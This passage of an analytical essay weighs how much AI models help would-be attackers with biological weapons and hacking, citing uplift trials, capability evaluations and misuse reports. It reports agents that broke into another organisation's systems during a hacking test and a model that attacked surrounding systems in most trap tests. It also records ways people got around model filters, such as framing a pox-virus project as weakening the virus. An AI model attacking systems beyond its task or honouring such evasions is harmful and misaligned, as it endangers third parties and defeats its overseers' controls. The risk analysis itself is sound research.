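People can also try more than once. If each of the 100 made ten independent attempts a year, the billion-user case would produce about ten attacks instead of one. Real attempts are not independent, because someone who is careless once will probably be careless again, and each attempt gives a supplier or neighbour another chance to notice. But someone who used a model to work out why the last attempt failed would be more likely to succeed on the next.

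The formula works poorly for groups. A group can pool money and skills, so one determined organisation may be more dangerous than all 100 loners, and a leader can turn hundreds of followers into willing participants at once. The share of individuals who would try can also change. Amodei notes that serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and that mass shootings spread later, apparently because killers copied each other and not because of any new technology. Bostrom likewise thinks that one nuclear attack would give more people the idea. If they are right, the first successful attack with AI could lead to more attempts.

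The formula's largest omission is severity. It counts an attack that kills ten people the same as one that kills ten million. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which examines how smaller wars could affect the danger from terrorism, splits expected harm into the rate of attempts, their success rate and the severity of attacks. Its most confident conclusion is a rise in the success rate.

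Severity also changes which policies help. In the formula, halving the share of people who would try an attack halves the number of attacks. Yet Bostrom suggests that it would cut the risk of civilisation being devastated by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers such a disaster would take. It might take thousands of people who can each kill a million, or a single person who can kill everyone. Halving the number of willing people prevents the disaster only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one. If the number required could fall anywhere across four orders of magnitude, each equally likely, the chance of this is about 7.5%. So programmes that turn people away from violence could prevent many limited attacks but do little about the worst ones.

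### Who might attack first

The record so far gives sceptics some support. *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026), in CTC Sentinel, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, finds that terrorists after 9/11 only experimented with crude versions of such weapons, which killed few people. An earlier article in the same journal (2026) argues that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and that many of the feared uses of AI remain hypothetical. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that the effects will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important. However, history is weaker evidence than usual here, because the preference for simple weapons may partly reflect how hard complicated ones were to use.

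Both loners and organisations have begun to use AI. According to ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, Canadian police allege that a teenager arrested in Montreal in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack may have used AI to plan it. For *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Antonia Juelich (2026) interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, in 2025 and 2026. They told her that they had started using AI years earlier, and she reports that the group now uses it in combat as well as in daily operations. She also cites the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, which reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks. Safeguards on the main commercial models can therefore fail, though this finding doesn't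 show how much uplift the plans gave.

Juelich is also one of the researchers behind *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in October 2026. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out how it happened. The paper examines how particular mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. These predictions improve on most writing about AI terrorism, which can't be proved wrong because it warns only that something terrible may happen at some point.

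### What it costs to deny access

In the illustrative calculation, about ten million harmless people lose access to the stronger model for each would-be attacker who does. They include doctors, students, programmers and people trying to understand an illness they have. Despite his warnings, Amodei expects AI to bring enormous advances in biology, neuroscience and economic development, and reports that some of the best engineers he knows already leave almost all their programming to it.

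Restricting access to AI deprives people of benefits in a way that denying them bombs never did. M.G. Siegler argues in *AI Am Become Death* that the nuclear comparison fails for this reason, because AI has good uses and an atomic bomb has none. He sets aside nuclear power because people who make the comparison are thinking of the weapon. But nuclear power is the more instructive case, because some of AI's benefits could reach people as electricity does, through an institution that controls the dangerous part. A drug company with special access could use a restricted model to find a medicine, and patients would benefit without using the model themselves. Other benefits come only from using it directly, as when a shop owner builds her own software or someone far from a specialist asks about a symptom at night. An institution could provide some of that help, but more slowly and at a higher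 price, and many people would go without.

Noahpinion compares AI agents to cars. A driver can commit mass murder by driving into a crowd, but people are still allowed to own cars because controlling them as strictly as guns would devastate the economy. The comparison captures the harm of denying access, but it captures the danger less well. Drivers need licences, cars carry number plates, and the number of people one driver can kill is limited. The case for letting everyone have a useful but dangerous machine is much weaker if one misuse could kill millions.

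We can roughly estimate how much danger would justify a restriction, again using illustrative numbers. Suppose each of the billion users gains $100 a year from the stronger model. Limiting it to 10,000 people then gives up nearly $100 billion a year to prevent about one attack. Counting each death as a loss of $10 million, the restriction is worth its cost only if the average attack would kill about 10,000 people. That is more than three times the death toll of 9/11, but far below that of a bad pandemic.

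A narrower restriction changes the answer. Suppose everyone keeps the model but the developer blocks a few dangerous biological tasks, and one user in 10,000 has a legitimate need for them worth $1,000 a year. The cost falls to $100 million a year. If the block stops attackers as well as the broader restriction would, it is worth having even if the average attack would kill only ten people. The block itself can be fairly inexpensive to run. Amodei puts the cost of Anthropic's filters for bioweapon-related output at close to 5% of the total cost of running some of its models.

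Narrow restrictions are not always possible, because a dangerous ability can be almost the same as a useful one. Searching a hospital's software for flaws looks much the same whether the programmer wants to repair them or break in. A restriction that stops the hospital's staff from finding a flaw leaves it in place for any attacker who has another way to find it. Biology has this problem too, but Amodei is less hopeful that defenders can keep up there, because a pathogen spreads by itself while people have to organise testing, vaccination and treatment. A broad restriction is therefore easier to justify for dangerous biology than for computer security.

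Restricting access also gives power to those who keep it. Amodei worries mainly about small actors causing destruction, and about governments and large companies seizing power. Seizing power requires overcoming everyone else, so the danger comes from whoever is already strongest. If 10,000 people have a far better model than everyone else, the risk of a terrorist attack may fall while the risk of domination rises. Amodei also warns that overreacting to terrorism could lead towards an "autocratic surveillance state".

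The harm from restricting access to AI is easy to overlook because an attack has identifiable victims, while nobody can name the patient who would have lived if a researcher had been allowed a better model. Breaking Defense (2026) predicts that a major AI-enabled attack would make unpredictable, heavy-handed regulation more likely, including surveillance and limits on distributing models. It would be better to start assessing the harm from restrictions before such an attack than in the months after it.

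### Did nuclear weapons strengthen any individual?

The US president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch looks like an exception to the claim that nuclear weapons never made an individual more powerful. Gibbons explains that the president can give the order from anywhere on Earth, because an aide follows with a case known as the "football" and a card called the "biscuit" confirms the president's identity. In some other nuclear-armed countries, more than one person makes the decision.

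A president's power to order a nuclear strike belongs to the office. Presidents cannot sell it, and they lose it when their term ends. Even in office, they rely on the military to maintain the weapons and carry out the order. The distinction between office and person is less clear in a dictatorship. Kim Jong Un has no term limit, and North Korea's arsenal probably strengthens him personally by making it harder for foreign powers to remove him. But he still needs a state to build and launch the missiles. Nuclear weapons may strengthen a ruler personally, but they have never strengthened a private individual.

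A few powerful leaders also pose a different kind of danger than a billion ordinary users do. Bostrom points out that if only one person in a million would launch a nuclear first strike when able to, a handful of leaders with that ability would not be very alarming. The danger comes from incentives that would tempt a normal leader, above all the fear that the other side will strike first. Diplomacy can change these incentives. Among a billion users, the harm comes from the rare person who doesn't respond to normal incentives, so those incentives hardly matter.

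Like presidents, the heads of AI companies hold power through a job they can lose. OpenAI's board, for example, removed Sam Altman as CEO for a few days in November 2023. People can misuse a released model without holding office or commanding an army, and if they run an open-weight model themselves, no company can cut off their access.

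## How much does AI help someone make a biological weapon?

The number of attacks to expect depends partly on each attacker's chance of success, which AI could raise by making up for missing skill. Researchers have looked for this effect in biology with written tests, planning exercises and laboratory trials. AI helped beginners a great deal with written tasks, but much less, if at all, with hands-on laboratory work.

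### Why skill matters

Making a biological weapon requires a plan, materials and equipment, successful laboratory work, and a way to produce and release the agent. AI can help most with planning and with working out why an experiment failed. It can't do the bench work or supply a restricted organism. Materials are a weaker barrier than they are for nuclear weapons. Cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have made materials less of a bottleneck, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), so more depends on skill.

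Much of that skill is tacit knowledge. A trained biologist can tell from a slight change in appearance that a reaction is ready or that cells are unhealthy, and knows the steps that written instructions leave out. People usually learn this by working beside someone who already knows it. Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed because the group lacked such skill. An AI model that accepts photographs might be able to explain what went wrong in a particular failed experiment, which a textbook can't do.

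Specialists disagree about how much of a barrier this is. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people followed basic laboratory protocols, some with help from its model Claude and some with only the internet. The company saw no sign that AI helped, but both groups did surprisingly well. The pilot was too small and its tasks too easy to settle whether AI helps, but the result gave some reason to doubt that beginners are helpless without a teacher.

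### What the models know

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety released in April 2025. It has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems, and 57 expert virologists helped develop it, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. In the hardest format, an answer counts as correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

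Expert virologists averaged about 22% on the VCT. They answered questions in their own specialities and could look up anything, but could not ask colleagues or use AI. The best model of the time outscored 94% of them, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The top score on the VCT's text-only questions rose more than fourfold over that period, and OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as the experts. However, text-only questions are a minority of the test. In the version that the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes, 172 of the 279 questions include an image.

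The VCT also leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* therefore treats the test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack. A high score means a model can answer a well-framed question from a virologist, but a beginner may not know what to ask.

### Beginners at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested whether beginners could get this knowledge from the models. They gave people with little or no experience of complex biology eight sets of questions and computer tasks, including the VCT. Ten participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and alternated between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each usually did one longer task, either with AI or without it. The AI users could choose among several mid-2025 models, including o3,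 Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later, Claude Opus 4.

The main result is that AI multiplied beginners' odds of answering correctly by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Their accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so beginners with AI still got most answers wrong. On the VCT, they scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for beginners without AI and 22.2% for experts. Beginners with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while beginners had ample time (up to 13 hours on the longest tasks), so the comparison is less impressive than it sounds.

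In most cases a model working alone did better than a beginner using it. People sometimes overruled a correct answer or failed to ask for the help they needed.

AI made no detectable difference on one long virology task, where the group without it scored 58% and the group with it scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given everyone the key research paper. If so, much of AI's benefit comes from helping people find the right information, and someone who already has that information gains less from AI. The result is shaky, though, because part of the task's instructions was missing and the models refused some requests.

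Nearly 90% of the AI users gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards. This is evidence that safeguards of that period were inadequate, but weaker evidence than would come from a test in which people deliberately asked for help with a weapon.

### Planning a weapon on paper

Anthropic ran such a test in 2025, before releasing Claude Opus 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biosecurity specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed list of the necessary steps.

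The internet group averaged 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, each plus or minus 13 points, an uplift of 2.53 times. The uplift was 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, and had been 1.53 times with the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Every participant, with or without AI, made at least one critical error that would have made the plan fail.

Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that five times would add significant risk. A fivefold uplift was impossible, however, because the control group scored 25% and even a perfect plan would score only four times that. The company also set an alternative threshold of 0.8 on the raw scale. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to 2.8 to be reassuring, because the groups were small and Opus 4 had also improved on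 other tests. It could not rule out that the model needed stronger protection.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter rules called AI Safety Level 3. The rules aim to make the model harder to use for catastrophic harm and its weights harder to steal, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Filters check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous biological content.

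*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research group Epoch AI, assesses this decision fairly. It found no strong evidence in company evaluations that AI lets amateurs develop bioweapons, partly because such tests may miss important physical obstacles. It still considered the precaution largely justified because the tests made the danger plausible.

### Beginners in a laboratory

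The strongest evidence on physical laboratory work comes from a trial by Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. In the summer of 2025, Active Site put 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. It randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Nobody taught either group the techniques. The assessors did not know who had used AI, and the team registered its plan in advance.

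The participants worked on five tasks that together simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain a difference that small.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, but the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group had a higher completion rate on all but one of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across the four main tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results after the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is that AI gives a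 modest benefit, but it is quite possible that it gives none.

The trial found no significant difference on the main question, but it could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

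A real attacker would have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and combine the separate tasks into one project, none of which the participants had to do. But a determined attacker might spend years, while the participants had only eight weeks and could not study at home. Part of the funding came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with an interest in the answer, though the funders had no authority over the study's design.

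### Why paper and laboratory results differ

| Study | People | Models | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 and 47 beginners | Several from mid-2025 | About 17% of answers correct | About 5% |
| Anthropic, planning trial | Groups of 8 to 10 | Claude Opus 4 | Plans scored 63% | 25% |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 beginners | Several from mid-2025 | 5.2% finished the core tasks | 6.6% |

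All three studies used models of about the same generation, so better models can't explain the gap.

Part of the explanation is that experts write the test questions and include the right terms and relevant facts, whereas a beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong and then describe it. Hong and colleagues also found that the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. An expert would have caught many of these mistakes, but the participants often could not, and a single mistake can waste a week of laboratory work.

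Tacit knowledge probably explains some of the rest. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video shows the technique. But tacit knowledge was easier to acquire for some tasks than for others. Specialists had expected beginners to struggle with growing cells, which people traditionally learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it.

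The participants may also have used AI badly. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Better training might have helped them, although participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells, the only task where the researchers could check this. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

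### What has changed since mid-2025

The models in these studies are more than a year old. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes how the company assessed a much stronger model. Anthropic released the same model to the public as Claude Fable 5.1, with extra safeguards, and limited the less restricted Mythos version to vetted users.

Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help someone with a background such as an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the rare experts whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the lower threshold but not the higher one. Its summary states fairly firmly that the model has crossed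 the lower threshold, but the detailed discussion acknowledges that it is hard to be fully confident and calls the treatment conservative. Someone who reads only the summary could miss that the classification is a precaution.

Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the VCT, compared with 22% for experts. Two slightly older Claude models scored 55% and 59%, so the test is no longer much help in telling which new model is more dangerous. Specialists in biology and biodefence also tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. Their median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. None of them rated it equal to a world-leading expert.

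A defensive exercise provides some evidence of how much AI can help people who already have training. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably distinguish the plans of the two teams that included plant-disease specialists from those of the three that didn't. Seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model, but there was no comparison group without AI to test this. The biologists who didn't specialise in plant disease were also still professional microbiologists.

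The model still overstated how well its plans would work, guessed at some figures, and made errors of scale as large as a factor of ten. Users who knew how to challenge it caught these mistakes, while others went on to rely on them. This resembles what went wrong for the beginners in Active Site's laboratory and suggests that newer models still help trained people more than untrained ones.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, agrees that the model probably falls short of the higher threshold. But it notes that this judgement depends heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and it objects that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its biological and chemical findings. The objection is right, because Anthropic is assessing the danger of a model it wants to sell.

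According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its 2025 models were clearly too weak to give meaningful help to a sophisticated user doing dangerous biological research. Anthropic can no longer say this with confidence about its current models, and it now restricts a wide range of dual-use research questions on the strongest ones. We can't tell from Active Site's results whether these restrictions are necessary, and Hong and colleagues themselves warn against treating their findings as an estimate of the worst case.

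### Biological design models

Most of this evidence concerns general-purpose models that answer in ordinary language. Scientists also use *biological design models*, which learn from data such as protein structures or genetic sequences and predict or propose new ones. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is the best-known related tool.

Such models mainly help experts, because the user has to know what to ask for, judge whether the proposed design makes sense, and then make and test it in a laboratory. A beginner who can't grow cells gains little from a list of promising proteins. A design model might therefore help a capable team make a more harmful weapon, whereas a general-purpose model might increase the number of people who can make a known one.

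General-purpose models are starting to do some of the work of specialised design tools. Anthropic and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics compared Mythos 5.1 with 57 skilled people on a design task, and with specialised protein models on a prediction task. The outside reviewers thought the comparison with people might understate the model's ability, because they estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. If a chatbot can run specialised software and interpret the output, using design tools will require less expertise than it does now.

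### Who has tried to use AI this way

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All five biological cases in the report involve working scientists, several with links to state institutions or programmes. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names and countries, and it does not claim that any of them meant harm. It counted the cases as concerning because the research could serve a weapons programme and the users had got around the company's restrictions on access.

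- Scientists sought help with a grant application for work that could make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily. They intended to do it at a military research institute. Anthropic's filters blocked the original requests, but Claude later gave editorial help with the project's documents.
- A researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters kept this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company thinks they gave limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design.
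- A customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 write a complete grant application on pox viruses in about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, so the filters let it through.
- Two researchers used Claude for computational work on venoms and toxins. Both projects had largely medical aims and state support, and one of the researchers told Claude to keep the substances vague in official progress reports.

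None of these cases shows that anyone made a weapon. They range from an early-stage plan to finished documents and computer programs. The scientists already had the training and institutions that a lone amateur lacks. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* documents people breaking access rules to do risky research. That is weaker evidence than an attempt to build a weapon, so the report's conclusion that the debate is no longer about whether anyone would try to misuse AI is too strong for biological weapons. The think tank's view that the risks are manageable for now is better supported.

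The conventional weapons cases came closer to a working product. A small freelance team, which Anthropic believes had ties to a Russian regional university, wrote drone software that could choose human targets and order a strike without a person's approval, and was testing it on real hardware. A researcher in China built 12 versions of a program for planning how to jam and suppress air defences, and at one point set its default targets in Taiwan. Two other users, one in Russia and one in China, used Claude to buy restricted goods and study foreign weapons. These people got further partly because much of what they wanted was software or paperwork, which a model can produce itself.

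Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, and it can see only activity on its own service. Someone working alone who asked openly for help making a plague and was refused might not appear among them, and neither would anyone using an open-weight model at home. Even so, the biological cases resemble the history of nuclear weapons more than the feared scenario of a lone attacker. The people who came closest to dangerous work had laboratories and, in several cases, government support.

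### Could one person now cause mass casualties?

Small gains can compound, because an attacker has to succeed at every stage. Suppose, for illustration, that there are four stages and a beginner has a 10% chance at each. The chance of getting through all four is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01%, the starting figure in the earlier calculation of expected attacks.

| AI multiplies the chance at each stage by | Chance of completing all four | Overall increase |
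|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help) | 0.01% | none |
| 1.42 (Active Site's central estimate for one task) | about 0.04% | about 4 times |
| 2.62 (the top of its range) | about 0.47% | about 47 times |
| 3.16 | about 1% | about 100 times |

The hundredfold jump in that earlier calculation would therefore require AI to more than triple the chance of success at every stage, which is more than Active Site's results suggest mid-2025 models could do. The true increase was probably smaller than this table implies, because AI may do little for some stages, such as obtaining a restricted organism, and people who succeed at one stage are more likely than average to succeed at the next. In Hong and colleagues' own model, AI made finishing all three core tasks only about 1.3 times as likely. Newer models could raise these figures further, but written tests can't measure by how much.

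The evidence therefore supports the claim that AI gives beginners much better information and perhaps a modest advantage in the laboratory, but not the claim that it already gives an ordinary person the ability to cause mass casualties with biology. For the next few years, a trained insider like Bruce Ivins may be a more realistic danger than Amodei's "disturbed loner". Someone with a few years of training can ask precise questions and catch a model's mistakes, and may already have access to a laboratory. Active Site's trial can't show how much such a person would gain, because it admitted only people with two weeks or less of relevant hands-on experience.

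## How much does AI help someone attack computer systems?

An AI model with ordinary software tools can do much of a cyberattack alone, because the work is done on a computer. A beginner who wants to grow a virus still has to do the lab work, however good the AI's advice is. Researchers can therefore test AI's help with hacking far more directly than its help with biology. Spies and criminals have already used AI to hack real victims.

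### What an attack involves

An attacker first needs a way in, often a stolen password or an employee who falls for a fake email. Otherwise the attacker looks for a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software that lets people do things its makers never intended, and then writes an *exploit*, a program that uses the flaw to take control. Writing the exploit is often harder than finding the flaw. The most valuable flaws are *zero-days*, which the software's makers don't know about and so haven't fixed.

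The first machine an attacker breaks into rarely has everything they want and may hold nothing of interest, so they explore the network, collect more passwords and move from machine to machine until they find something worth stealing or sabotaging. Defenders can notice the intrusion at any point.

AI can help attackers in two ways. It can let novices do what experts could already do, which means more attacks of a familiar sort. It can also let experts do more, either by finding previously unknown flaws or by running dozens of attacks at once. Most tests measure what a model can do alone, which isn't quite the same as uplift, meaning how much it helps a person. But this difference matters less if a model can finish the job after a one-paragraph request, since the person asking needs hardly any skill.

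### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and, because of its hacking ability, gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days (previously unknown flaws) in every major operating system and web browser. The researchers put each program in an isolated environment, asked the model to look for a flaw, and left it to read the code and experiment. One flaw it found was 27 years old and let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. That search took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000, and also found several dozen other problems.

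The biggest change from earlier models was in writing exploits. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, all of which Mozilla had since repaired, the model produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in a rerun of the experiment. This ability came with general improvements in programming and reasoning, not from specific training, and the same improvements made the model better at repairing software. A developer therefore can't keep a model from gaining this ability just by not training it to write exploits.

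The model found a serious flaw in software that cloud companies use to keep their customers' programs apart, but it could not turn the flaw into a working exploit.

Sceptics also asked how often the model was wrong. Security contractors had checked 198 of its reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) called such results "a highlight reel" and pointed out that Anthropic had not disclosed how often the unfiltered model raised false alarms. If a model raises thousands of them, a skilled person still has to sort through the output. This is a good objection, but it is weaker for the kind of flaw that Carlini and colleagues mostly looked for, because software can check automatically whether the flaw is real. False alarms may also trouble attackers less than defenders, because an attacker can often just try the exploit,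 while a defender has to investigate each alarm.

### The British government's tests

Anthropic was describing its own product, so outside tests are stronger evidence. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos Preview two kinds of exercise, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In the shorter ones, a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025.

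The longer exercises simulate whole networks. One has 32 steps, from scouting a company's network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Another simulates an organisation with industrial equipment. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI tested within weeks. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reports the results for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

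| Model | Took over the company network | Completed the industrial exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | never (16 of 32 steps on average) | never |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts (22 steps on average) | never |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 attempts | never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

These networks were easier targets than many real ones because the models started with access, nobody was defending the networks, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended business systems once someone had given it network access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

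A success rate of 30% is also more dangerous than it sounds if an attacker can keep trying. If the attempts were independent, ten of them would give a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7¹⁰). A company might notice the first failure and shut the attacker out, but a criminal who doesn't care which company to rob can try ten different ones.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a range of tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that this led some people to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated its model's abilities. The result doesn't show that Mythos Preview was weak, only that it wasn't unique. If anything, it is more worrying that two companies reached a similar level at almost the same time.

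AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted.

### The stronger models of late 2026

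In May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they expected models as strong as Mythos Preview to be widely available within six to twelve months. Part of their evidence was ExploitBench, a test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. It gives a model known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview used 21 of the 41 flaws to take full control of that part of the browser, while no other model did so even once with the same set-up.

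Less than four months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which got a perfect score on ExploitBench. The company worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 newer flaws. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days that hadn't been deliberately included in the test. These results come from the version for approved security work. The ordinary version has safeguards that block much of this activity.

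OpenAI classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability (*Path to Astra*, 2026). A model qualifies if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a high-level goal. In tests by OpenAI's specialists, Astra broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

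The security company Irregular reached more cautious conclusions in an outside evaluation. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges on real software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In separate exercises on evasion, Astra succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 51% for its predecessor. AISI's networks are undefended, so they don't test evasion, the skill that improved least.

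The two assessments are not entirely consistent, perhaps partly because OpenAI's specialists led the tests on particular targets, while Irregular used a fixed set of challenges. OpenAI's threshold also requires success against "many" hardened systems, and results from one browser and one operating system are rather weak evidence of that. Treating the model as Critical was still a sensible precaution.

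Anthropic rated Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, both released in September, as its strongest models for cyber tasks so far. Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all of the company's tests.

AI agents sometimes attack computer systems without anyone intending them to. Earlier in 2026, agents taking a hacking test broke into another organisation's systems. OpenAI calls this the Hugging Face incident, after the company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later set traps to see whether its models would attack surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did.

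### What we know about beginners

No one seems to have published a trial of beginners in cybersecurity like Active Site's in biology. This is odd, because a hacking trial would be much easier to run. Hong and colleagues needed 39 four-hour sessions in a biosafety laboratory, while a hacking trial would need little more than computers and a practice network.

The most striking evidence about beginners is an anecdote. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview one evening to find a way to take over a computer remotely, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. This suggests very large uplift, but engineers at an AI company are not typical beginners, and Carlini and colleagues don't say how many such requests failed.

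Records of misuse give broader but less direct evidence. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports an analysis by Anthropic's investigators of 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The investigators gave each account a risk score based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the possible harm. The user's technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation). The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain some of the increase.

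Most of these people were still using AI to prepare for attacks. About 69% used it to develop tools, mainly malicious software, and only 6.5% used it to move through a network they had entered. The score measures how worrying the activity looked, not whether an attack succeeded, so it can't show that an unskilled person with Claude does as much damage as a skilled one.

### A spying campaign run largely by AI

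In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms that a few of the attempts succeeded.

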